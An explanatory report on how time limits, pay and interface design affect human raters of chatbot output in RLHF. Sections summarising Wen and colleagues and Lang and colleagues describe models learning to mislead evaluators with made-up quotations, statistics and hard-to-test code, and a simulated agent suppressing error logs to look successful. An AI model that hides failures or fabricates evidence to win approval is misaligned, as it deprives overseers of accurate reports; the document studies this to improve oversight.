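# Attention limits of human raters when feedback interfaces show more information

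## What do raters see, and how long do they have to judge it?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, pay many thousands of people to judge what the models write. These people are called raters, annotators or labellers. The companies use some ratings only to measure how good a model is, and others as training data, where a mistake can carry over into the next model.

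Raters work under time pressure, often on subjects they do not know well, and they miss errors, especially in long or confident answers. One proposed remedy is to show them more information, such as the sources behind a claim or a second AI's criticism of the answer. This may expose errors they would have missed, but it takes time to read and may itself be wrong. The participants in many of the experiments on this remedy were students, crowdworkers or ordinary users, whose available time and motives differ from those of a paid rater.

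### How a rating becomes training data

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two or more responses to a prompt, such as a user's question, and a rater picks the best one or gives each a score. A recorded choice is called a preference label. Developers use a large set of these labels to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate a response. They then train the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores more highly.

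A reward model gives each response a number, r. The standard way to connect these numbers to raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two responses have equal scores, raters are expected to split evenly between them. A gap of 1 means that about 73% of raters prefer the higher-scoring response. Training finds the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable, using a formula that doesn't account for whether a response is true. Suppose response A contains a false date, response B has the right one, and 60% of raters choose A because it reads better. The best-fitting gap is then about 0.4 in favour of A, and later training pushes the chatbot towards answers like A. Hiring more raters of the same kind does not help, because it only makes the 60% estimate more precise.

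Developers ask raters for different kinds of judgment. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, raters ranked several outputs for each prompt, which yields a comparison for every pair, and also scored overall quality from 1 to 7. Most later developers collect only two-way choices because they believe people compare more reliably than they score. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this belief in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* by having 33 graduate students label 720 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset, once by scoring each response alone and once by choosing between the two. Agreement between students was about the same either way, so the study does not support the idea that choices make better data.

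### The standard rating screen

The rating interface is the screen that shows the output, the question to answer and any added material. The standard version shows very little. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version, in which crowdworkers see two responses and choose the more helpful one. ChatGPT shows its ordinary users a similar comparison. The rater has to read the conversation so far and both responses in full, then work out which passages correspond. After much looking back and forth, the rater forms a preference on each difference and weighs them all to make one choice.

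Anyone can try a public version of this screen at compar:IA, a French government service. A visitor types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). The visitor may continue the conversation, react to individual messages or vote for one of the models. Visitors, all unpaid volunteers, had cast more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. The site withholds the models' names until after the feedback to keep a model's reputation from swaying the vote, so leaving information off the screen can be a sound design decision.

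The standard screen also omits the sources for a response's claims and any record of the reasoning that led to it, which makes the response harder to judge. When the output comes from an agent, an AI system that carries out a task with tools such as a web browser, the rater sees the final message but not the actions behind it. The rater can't check a claim such as "I have booked the cheapest flight" without leaving the screen.

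### Time, pay and expertise

A rater's attention budget is the time and effort they can or will spend on one item. Reading alone can use it up. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary pace for English prose, reading two 350-word responses once takes about three minutes.

The best-known account of this work, *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), drew on internal instructions and interviews with six Google contract workers. The shortest deadline in those instructions was three minutes. Pay started at $14 an hour, or 70 cents for a three-minute task. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* reports limits from 60 seconds to several minutes during the same period, and some raters complained that they had no time to research technical topics. A rater of Google's search results who wrote for Fortune (2024) also worked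 with a timer and had a few minutes per result, which the rater thought was too little for the job.

Under the instructions that Alba obtained, raters were to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a "quick web search", and they did not need to do a "rigorous fact check" to rate helpfulness. In one worked example, an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines treated this mistake as minor for that question. That rule is defensible for rating helpfulness, but a reward model trained on such ratings learns little about dates. Errors could matter more in other examples, such as one about the dosage of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug.

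Google disputed parts of this account. It told Alba that some of the workers may have been rating tone or presentation, not accuracy. If so, overlooking a wrong date would not mean they had failed at their task. Google also said that the ratings did not directly affect its models' output and that it had other ways to improve accuracy. It denied that an automated system flagged workers for exceeding time targets.

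Raters may also lack the expertise to judge a response. Until late 2024, raters at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic who worked on Gemini, Bard's successor, could skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise in, say, coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, relaying a December 2024 TechCrunch report, describes new instructions that told them not to skip such prompts, but to rate the parts they understood and note their lack of knowledge. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, which is true but doesn't explain who checks the specialist content.

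By 2026 the companies had moved part of the work to specialists, and pay had spread out enormously:

| Work | Hourly pay | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| US doctors evaluating AI responses, Outlier (Scale AI's platform) | up to $180 | advertised |
| Tagalog-language work in the Philippines, Outlier | up to $7.50 | advertised |
| Generalists checking AI search output for errors, Mercor | $50 | job listing |
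| Average AI trainer | $31 | Mercor's compilation from job sites |
| Simple tasks | $12–25 | the same compilation |

The Outlier rates come from Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), which reports on an essay by Yale researcher Julián Posada. The generalist rate is from CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, and the last two figures are from Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. Advertised rates overstate earnings when part of people's working time is unpaid, as it often is. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 survey of platform workers in the Global South who spent about 34% of their working time unpaid.

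Raters with better credentials do not clearly get more time. Posada cites the journalist Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 workers on these platforms; nearly all described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay. In bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), a communications specialist using the name Victoria describes a project for a leading AI laboratory on which the client sharply cut the time per task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. She does not give the old or new limit in minutes. Under that rule, a rater who stops to check a doubtful claim may not be paid for the task. Some raters look for shortcuts. Mercor requires time-tracking software partly to stop contractors from using AI to critique the AI, and a spokeswoman told Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* that the company had caught some doing so. A rater may therefore be reading AI assistance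 that the interface's designer did not provide.

These accounts come mostly from workers with grievances, a handful per project, and nobody can say how typical they are. The laboratories disclose little about their practices. CBS News reports that job postings typically do not name the AI developer and that workers sign non-disclosure agreements. The number of Google's AI contractors is not public, though a labour organiser quoted in The Nation (2025) put it at up to 12,000, spread over seven to ten firms. Termignon and colleagues note that outsiders generally cannot access the preference data of proprietary systems. The figures in minutes above date from 2023 and 2024 and do not show what limits are in force at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google today. These accounts also do not establish what share of paid raters see anything beyond the responses themselves.

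### What an interface can add

Six kinds of added material recur in the research. The invented examples below illustrate each kind using the *Moonwalker* answer from Google's guidelines. Each example is something a rater might see next to the sentence "Michael Jackson starred in *Moonwalker*, released in 1983."

| Addition | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Search results or verbatim quotations, without an AI's conclusion about them | A line from a film database: "*Moonwalker* (1988)" |
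| Explanation | An AI's own argument for why the output is right or wrong | "The date fits, because Jackson made his long videos around *Thriller*, in 1983." |
| Verdict | An AI's stated judgement, shown before the rater decides | "Inaccurate" |
| Critique | AI-written text that points out supposed flaws | "The release date is wrong. The film came out in 1988." |
| Reasoning trace | The written steps a model gives on the way to its answer | "Jackson's best-known film work is the *Thriller* video. That was 1983. *Moonwalker* is from the same period, so 1983." |
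| Action log | A record of what an agent did | Searched "Michael Jackson film 1983"; opened a page on the *Thriller* video; opened no page on *Moonwalker*; wrote the answer |

The additions require different work from the rater. A verdict takes a second to read and requires no inference, so its usefulness depends on how often it is right and whether the rater can tell when it is wrong. The database line shows that the date is wrong, provided the rater notices that the years differ. The action log doesn't state that the date is wrong, so the rater has to infer from a missing step that the agent never looked it up. The explanation in the table is a fluent argument for the wrong date.

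Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* describes a 2023 task that showed Google's raters a user's question, an AI response and, as evidence, a few AI-generated sentences with their sources. Google warned in its own document that these sentences might misrepresent the sources or add information absent from them, so the raters had to check the sentences against the sources, in as little as three minutes.

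### How researchers measure label quality

Label quality is how well labels match what careful, informed judges would say. The direct measure is accuracy against gold labels, the answers a study treats as correct. Gold labels are easy to defend when the researchers planted the error themselves or the question has a known answer, but harder to defend for a question like "which response is more helpful?" Shi and colleagues, who tested a redesigned layout, used crowd votes in Anthropic's public dataset as their gold labels, so "accuracy" in that study means agreement with an earlier crowd, whose members may have missed the same errors.

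A total accuracy score can also mislead when the task is to find errors. A rater who marks every answer as faulty catches every error but also raises a false alarm on every sound answer. A study of added material needs to count both caught errors and false alarms.

Where no gold labels exist, researchers measure agreement between raters instead. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students made the same choice on 59% of the pairs. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.40. Individual students were hardly more consistent, as a student's choice between two responses matched the choice implied by that student's separate scores only 60% of the time.

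The rate at which raters agree limits how accurate they can be on average. If every pair had one right choice, two raters who agree on 59% of pairs could both be right on those, but at most one of them could be right on each of the remaining 41%, so their average accuracy could not exceed 79.5%. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, because two raters misled by the same confident tone will agree and both be wrong. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models agreed with one another more than the students did, and they suspect the models share a bias. They also found that dropping the most disputed pairs raised kappa from 0.40 to 0.64, and they call the remaining pairs high-quality data. That label seems too generous, because removing disputed pairs was bound to raise agreement, and the filter may discard pairs on which one rater caught an error that the other missed.

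### Over-reliance and under-reliance

When the added material comes from an AI, a rater can go wrong by trusting it too much or too little.

| | Rater accepts the assistance | Rater rejects the assistance |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistance is right** | Correct judgement | Under-reliance |
| **Assistance is wrong** | Over-reliance, if the rater would have done better alone | Correct judgement |

Because of the condition in the lower left cell, experiments that measure over-reliance need a comparison group that judges the same items without help. Some raters who accept a wrong verdict would have made the same mistake unaided, so the verdict did not cause their error.

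Suppose raters judge whether each of 100 answers contains an error, and get 70 right on their own. They are then shown an AI verdict on each answer, and 80 of the verdicts are right. If they accept 72 of the right verdicts and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, they judge 80 answers correctly (the 72 plus the 8 wrong verdicts they rejected), a gain of ten points. But on the 20 answers where the AI is wrong, they make 12 mistakes, compared with 6 at their usual error rate.

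## What do raters miss in long or confident answers?

Raters may skim, defer to assertive text, or miss factual errors. Any one of these problems can occur without the others, though people tend to conflate them. For example, a rater may read every word of an answer and still not know that a date in it is wrong.

Eye-tracking and logs of time per item show fairly directly how much raters read, but researchers can't observe deference to confident answers, so they infer it when raters miss more errors in text that sounds confident. Researchers can count missed errors against gold labels, but they can't tell from the count why a rater missed them.

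### How much of a response raters read

Raters do not look at every word, even in short responses. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eyes of 24 people, all with at least a master's degree, as they judged pairs of responses from OASST1, a public dataset of conversations with an assistant. The participants saw and rated one response at a time, then chose the better of the two. They could skip prompts they didn't know enough about. The responses averaged 58 words, and the participants' eyes never rested on about half of the words.

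The skipped words are less of a problem than they sound, because skilled readers pass over many short, predictable words in any text and still take them in. The software also assigned each pause of the eye to the nearest word, which probably made some words look skipped when they weren't. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues planted no errors in the responses, so their data can't show whether the skipped words mattered.

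They also found that people spent slightly more time per word on rejected responses than on preferred ones. These labels come from the original dataset, not from the 24 participants' choices. People may slow down when they read weak text. But the preferred responses were also longer, so people may instead skim more as responses get longer.

Time logs are cruder, though they cover longer texts. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories on six dimensions. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. At 240 words a minute, reading both stories once takes 225 seconds, so the fastest annotator either read at more than twice that speed or skipped parts.

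The researchers kept the data from one unusually fast annotator, an English major and professional reader whose pace stayed steady and whose ratings did not skew the combined result. The median time per judgement was 5.2 minutes, enough to read both stories with more than a minute to spare. So raters on the same task differ in whether they skim. There is no agreed right answer for how much psychological depth a story has, so we can't tell from these times whether the fast readers judged any worse.

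### Assertive wording

Much of the evidence that raters defer to tone comes from *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). Native English speakers recruited on Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, judged news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The main text mentions no time limit.

Their first study covered 900 outputs, most of them written by AI models. One group of crowdworkers checked each output for ten kinds of error: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, exceeding a chatbot's scope, repetition, refusal to answer, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual error, inconsistency with the request, and self-contradiction. A separate group scored the same outputs for overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Using separate groups matters because a person who has just marked an error is likely to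 give a lower score.

The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request lowered it much less.

Factual errors may lower ratings so little because raters notice and forgive them, or because raters don't notice them. The regression can't separate these explanations, because crowdworkers also marked the errors. They agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals).

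Carelessness doesn't explain the pattern. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included answers that a model had written for a different prompt, and raters scored the mismatched answer below the answer it was paired with over 97% of the time. This test was easy, though, because a rater can spot an answer about the wrong subject from its first line, while checking a date requires knowing it or looking it up.

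Raters also marked the mismatched answers as less factual and more self-contradictory than correctly paired answers, although pairing an answer with the wrong prompt changes neither property. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general opinion of a response early on, which then affects how they mark specific errors.

A second study, of 1,500 outputs, varied tone and language complexity. The researchers gave the models instructions, hidden from the raters, to respond either in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Another pair of instructions varied the complexity. One group of raters scored quality, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. To create gold labels, the three researchers checked 300 examples for each error type themselves.

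Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors and inconsistencies than the researchers did. The gap was wider for assertive outputs and narrower for cautious ones. This comparison excludes refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% of outputs under an instruction to be cautious. Complex language had no comparable effect, as crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors hardly varied with it.

The gold labels are open to challenge because the people who made them had also proposed the hypothesis and written the tone instructions. Hosking and colleagues concede that the labels are not strictly unbiased. Length is another problem. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong and gave crowdworkers fewer errors to miss.

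But length can't easily explain the whole result. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, yet crowdworkers marked more errors in the cautious ones. If shorter text had only given crowdworkers fewer errors to find, they should have marked fewer. Something about the cautious outputs made raters more willing to mark errors, and tone is the obvious candidate. Raters may not have examined the claims more closely, though. Cautious outputs also received the lowest quality scores, so raters may have disliked them overall and marked them down on everything, as they did with the mismatched answers.

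Quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness scores and 0.53 with complexity scores, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. These correlations don't show what causes what, because good answers may also sound confident. Either way, a reward model trained on these scores would learn to favour confident text.

Hosking and colleagues found what they call preliminary evidence of this in Llama 2 13B, which its developers had trained with RLHF. It sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score, but the models differed in more than their training method.

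### Wrong answers that evaluators accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the errors people missed under a time limit. Raters judged a model's outputs from before and after RLHF and were not told which version had produced them.

In the question-answering task, 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes per item. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each item contained a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. The gold label was the answer that three to five people had settled on with no time limit.

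In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests in the dataset, which averaged 34 per problem. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

Training barely made the models more accurate, but it made people more likely to approve their outputs:

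| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; reward model built for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Questions; reward model built on general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming; two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

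The figures for how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, which makes the comparison fair. Evaluators who judged the model trained with the task-specific reward did worse than the 50% error rate expected from guessing between two answers.

Evaluators did not put in less effort after the model was trained. On the questions, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained version (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people.

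Training had made the outputs harder to fault. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often incoherent, and sometimes started in favor of one answer and ended in favor of the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and included more convincing made-up quotations and statistics. Its programs became harder to read and passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. One wrong program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The model's program for the same problem before training passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, and its mistake was easy to find.

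These changes alter much more than tone. An evaluator who accepts a made-up statistic is relying on false evidence, so we can learn little from the study about the effect of a confident manner alone.

The time limit also caused some of the evaluators' errors. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly 3,750 words. Reading one at 240 words a minute takes nearly 16 minutes. In three minutes, an evaluator could read about a fifth of it, even without stopping to read the model's argument, so evaluators had to skim. Wen and colleagues did not run a group with more time, so it is unclear how many of the wrong answers a slower reader would have caught.

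*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) raises a serious objection to the training half of the experiment. It reports that the code cut the stories so short during training that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could only reward answers for sounding plausible.

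When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested this in only one setting, with the general reward model. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore also depended on something other than the missing text.

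Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that limited information was a deliberate part of the design, because human evaluators work with limited information too. Chandna and colleagues reply that the Wen paper never mentions this choice. They also found that the programming set-up cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and capped the length of programs, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators struggled to read.

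The objection badly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, at least to the extent reported. It weakens the finding about evaluators much less, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and the evaluators did accept more wrong answers when the model argued for them more skilfully. It is still unclear how often a properly trained model would write such arguments.

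### Errors that are not there

Raters can also mark errors that aren't there. In *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), 124 crowdworkers marked errors in short AI-written hotel blurbs by comparing each blurb with a longer description. Experts at the hotel-search company trivago, whose review served as the gold standard, examined 60 of the marks and found that 32 pointed to no actual error.

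Only 24% of the crowdworkers passed the attention checks, despite a bonus for passing. In one check, the error was a mention of Hudson River views in a blurb for a hotel in Dubai. Workers who failed may still have noticed this error, since marking too much was a common fault.

False alarms were more common when the hotel description was longer. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers who couldn't quickly find a claim in the description marked it as an error, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the browser's search function. If so, raters who lack time or patience may either accept or reject a claim they haven't checked, depending on what the task seems to ask of them. Someone told to highlight errors may feel that marking none looks like poor work.

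This result also means that Hosking and colleagues' undercount could be smaller than the true number of missed errors, because it compares overall error rates. Crowdworkers who miss 30 real errors and report 10 false ones produce the same total as crowdworkers who miss 20 and report no false ones.

### Changes over a session

Paid raters judge many items in a row, so a short experiment may overstate how well they judge. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, summarises work on hate speech in which annotators became slightly less likely to label a statement hateful or offensive as the task went on. Beck notes that survey researchers know a good deal about people who rush or give the same answer to everything, but that annotation researchers have studied these habits much less.

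*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger decline. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral and so on. Over about ten weeks, their agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the last. Two of the three also increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which may mean they had stopped thinking about each tweet.

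The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady, and agreement dropped most sharply after their pace had levelled off. A steady pace, like that of the fast reader in the story study, is therefore weak evidence of steady attention.

Fatigue is only one possible cause of the fall in agreement. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students had labelled within the same minute, and 0.65 on tweets they had labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the growing gaps to university deadlines. But near-perfect agreement is surprising on a task where the line between negative and neutral is often unclear, and students who labelled a tweet within the same minute may have been sitting in the same room. The paper says that they worked independently and could not see each other's labels, but some of the early agreement could still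 have come from talking. The study had no outside gold labels, so it can't show whether the students became less accurate as their agreement fell.

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that when people labelled preferences with ordinary two-way choices, taking about 45 seconds per example, quality declined by 0.08 an hour. This is weak evidence because only five people used each labelling method and the paper promotes its own method, which did best, with a decline of 0.03 an hour.

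Ratings can depend on the previous item as well as the number of items. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found in three crowdsourced datasets that a poor item could push the next rating up or down. These effects can occur even when raters aren't tired, and shuffling the order for each person should help average them out.

### Separating length, tone and time

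Long answers are often confident too, so it is hard to tell whether length or confidence misleads people. Hosking and colleagues cite a study by Kabir and colleagues (2023) in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The explanation offered was that the answers were wordy and chatty, which doesn't separate the effect of length from that of tone.

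Length alone is likely to make raters miss more errors when time is short. Suppose a rater has three minutes, reads at 240 words a minute and needs 30 seconds to check a claim. A 120-word answer with six claims takes 30 seconds to read and leaves time for five checks. If one claim is false and the rater picks claims at random, the chance of catching it is 5 in 6. A 480-word answer with 24 claims takes two minutes to read and leaves time for two checks, so the chance of catching one false claim falls to 1 in 12.

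Real raters check the claims that look doubtful rather than picking at random, and an assertive sentence may look less doubtful than a hesitant one. On this account, length limits how many claims a rater can check, and tone affects which ones.

The experiments above don't directly test what raters miss in long or confident answers. Hosking and colleagues changed the tone, but the length changed with it. Wen and colleagues kept the time limit fixed and changed the arguments. Abdulmumin and colleagues found almost no link between length and agreement, but their longest category began at only 16 tokens. A cleaner test would put the same false claim into short and long answers, write each in a cautious and an assertive tone, and vary the time allowed.

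Whether length or confident tone is the main problem would affect how developers spend money on raters. If it is length, they can shorten the answers or pay raters for more time. Extra time may do little about tone, because a rater who sees no reason to doubt a claim has no reason to check it.

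## Why could more information make a judgement worse?

Extra information can expose mistakes that a rater would otherwise miss. There is also a theoretical argument for showing raters more, based on how training uses labels from people who can't see what happened.

### What training rewards when raters see only part

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies RLHF under partial observability, meaning that the rater sees only some of what the model did. The rater has to guess the rest, so training rewards whatever leads the rater to guess that things went well.

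In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. The rater sees only a log. The agent can install CUDA with normal logging, install it with error messages suppressed, or stop after the drivers. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and a working CUDA adds 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more.

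Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. If it fails with errors suppressed, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after the drivers, and the rater considers the two equally likely. The hidden failure is worth −5 and stopping is worth 1, so the rater values that log at −2. The rater correctly values an openly logged failure at −4.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
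|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA with errors suppressed | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

When Lang and colleagues simulated this case, the agent learned to suppress the errors. They call this deceptive inflation.

A more suspicious rater would remove the incentive to hide errors, but suspicion can also lead the agent to make worse choices. Suppose CUDA installs only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers. A rater who is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure will mark down an agent that rightly stopped. In the simulation, the agent learned to attempt the installation anyway, with logging on, for a true average of −2.5 instead of 1. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification: the agent does worse work to avoid looking bad. They prove that if no behaviour is both truly best and best in the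 rater's eyes, training will produce deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that a given state always produces the same observation.

Better training can't always make up for the missing information. Lang and colleagues also tried a training method that accounted for the rater's exact beliefs. It fixed the second case but not the first, where the agent still hid errors. If two outcomes look the same in the log, the rater's choices can't be used to work out how much better one is than the other. A log that showed every command would let the rater tell them apart.

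This is a good argument for showing raters what an agent did, but the simulated rater reads the log instantly and works out the expected value of what the log leaves out. Lang and colleagues concede that real people don't calculate this way, and they expect that in practice the relevant line would be one of thousands in the log.

### Why an ideal reasoner loses nothing

One source of information is more informative than a second if a person can do at least as well with it in every possible decision. The mathematician David Blackwell took this definition from earlier work and proved, in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), that the first source meets it exactly when someone could produce the second source from the first by discarding detail or adding noise.

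A screen with an added panel meets this condition, because a rater can cover the panel and see the old screen. Added information that takes no effort to use therefore can't lower an ideal reasoner's average performance, even if the information is poor. This isn't guaranteed when a designer replaces one kind of material with another, such as a source with a critique.

An invented example shows how the ideal reasoner avoids being harmed by extra information. Suppose 30 of every 100 answers contain an error. A rater who knows only this does best to accept every answer, and gets 70 right. The interface then adds an AI verdict that is right 60% of the time, on sound and faulty answers alike. It flags 18 of the 30 faulty answers and 28 of the 70 sound ones. A flagged answer is still more likely to be sound than faulty, so the ideal reasoner ignores the flags and gets 70 right.

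A rater who follows every verdict gets only 60 right, and one who gives in to a third of the flags gets about 67. To avoid this loss, a rater has to know roughly how reliable the verdict is, be able to disregard it, and still have enough time to judge after reading it.

### Reading takes time from checking

Economists study limited attention under the name rational inattention. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) models a person as a communication channel of limited capacity, whose actions can respond only to the information that gets through. The theory measures information in bits, and picking out one false claim among 20 equally suspicious ones takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

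In symbols, the person chooses what to notice, s, about the state of the world, x, and then an action, a, so as to

maximise E[u(a, x)] subject to I(x; s) ≤ κ

Here u is the payoff, I(x; s) is the number of bits that s reveals about x, and κ is the person's capacity. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) explains that the theory assumes people take in the information most valuable for the decision, up to that capacity. Their attention limits what they take in, even when every fact is on the screen.

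An extra panel could make a judgement worse by taking a rater's attention away from something more useful. Raters often can't tell how useful a panel is before reading it, and the instructions may require them to read it anyway. The panel wouldn't harm the judgement of a rater who could tell and was free to skip it, because they would do so whenever something else deserved the attention more.

The following illustration is constructed, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. An answer contains 20 claims, one of them false, and the rater checks claims at random until time runs out. The chance of catching the false claim is

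P = d(T − c) / (20t)

where T is the total time, c is the time it takes to read the added panel, t is the time per check, and d is the chance that a check of the false claim succeeds, set here at 0.9. Without the panel, c is 0 and each check takes 30 seconds. The panel takes 60 seconds to read, but it cuts each check to 15 seconds, perhaps by quoting the relevant sources.

| Total time | Chance of a catch without the panel | Chance of a catch with the panel |
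|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 13.5% (3 checks) | 9% (2 checks) |
| 120 seconds | 18% (4 checks) | 18% (4 checks) |
| 180 seconds | 27% (6 checks) | 36% (8 checks) |

The same panel helps a rater with three minutes and harms a rater with a minute and a half. If t₀ is the time per check without the panel and t₁ the time with it, the two screens break even at

T = c·t₀ / (t₀ − t₁)

which is 60 × 30 / 15, or 120 seconds. A panel that doesn't make checks any faster never breaks even in this model, however much time the rater has.

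The model omits the time needed to read the answer itself. At 20 words per claim, the answer would be 400 words and take 100 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. The break-even point would then be 220 seconds, which is longer than the three-minute deadline in Google's 2023 instructions. A rater with that deadline would have 80 seconds left after reading the answer, and the panel would cut the chance of a catch from 12% to 6%.

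Real raters don't check claims at random, so a panel that draws attention to the false claim could help far more than the formula suggests, and one that draws attention to sound claims could do more harm. The model also leaves out false alarms, fatigue, answers with several errors, and raters who stop before their time is up.

Finally, the model keeps d at 0.9 whatever the panel contains. If the panel included a persuasive argument for the false claim, d would be lower, because some raters would check the claim and still accept it. At three minutes, the panel's advantage would disappear if d fell to 0.675.

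### How extra material redirects attention

Raters also choose which parts of an answer to examine, and the screen can influence that choice. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, modelled an adviser who decides what information to give someone who finds it effortful to process. The adviser wants a good decision, regardless of how much effort it takes the other person. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that giving full information is always best only if the decision involves a single issue. If it involves several, the adviser can sometimes improve the decision by withholding information about one, so that the person attends to another.

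In an invented case with two issues, style and facts, a rater has to pick the better of two responses. Each percentage point of accuracy is worth one unit of effort to them.

| What the rater examines | Accuracy | Effort | Accuracy minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0 | 50 |
| Style | 70% | 5 | 65 |
| Facts | 82% | 20 | 62 |
| Style and facts | 86% | 25 | 61 |

The rater looks only at style because that gives the best return on effort. If the designer removes formatting and other style cues, the rater's best remaining option is to check the facts. Accuracy then rises from 70% to 82%, which benefits the developer but leaves the rater slightly worse off.

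Withholding information works only because the developer wants more effort than the rater would choose to give. The designer must also know which issue matters. For example, removing the formatting would ruin a label meant to capture style. Lipnowski and colleagues' theorem therefore shows that withholding information can help, but not that it would help on any particular rating screen.

### Why people accept a conclusion they could check

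Even with plenty of time, people find it hard to judge independently after reading an AI's conclusion. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which people did worse on the items the AI got wrong than they would have alone. Adding an explanation generally did not help. One account is that people anchor on the AI's answer and don't move far enough away from it. Another is that the mere presence of an explanation makes people trust the AI more.

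Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that over-reliance is partly a choice, in which people accept an AI's answer when the gain from a correct answer doesn't seem worth the effort of checking. An explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task from scratch, and many explanations don't do this. For example, checking an AI's argument about a long passage can take as much effort as reading the passage.

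The studies tested this account using mazes, with participants recruited through Prolific. Each maze had four possible exits but only one could be reached, so the correct answer was beyond dispute. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In most of the studies, participants received $4 for about 20 minutes' work. The description of the method mentions no time limit for individual mazes.

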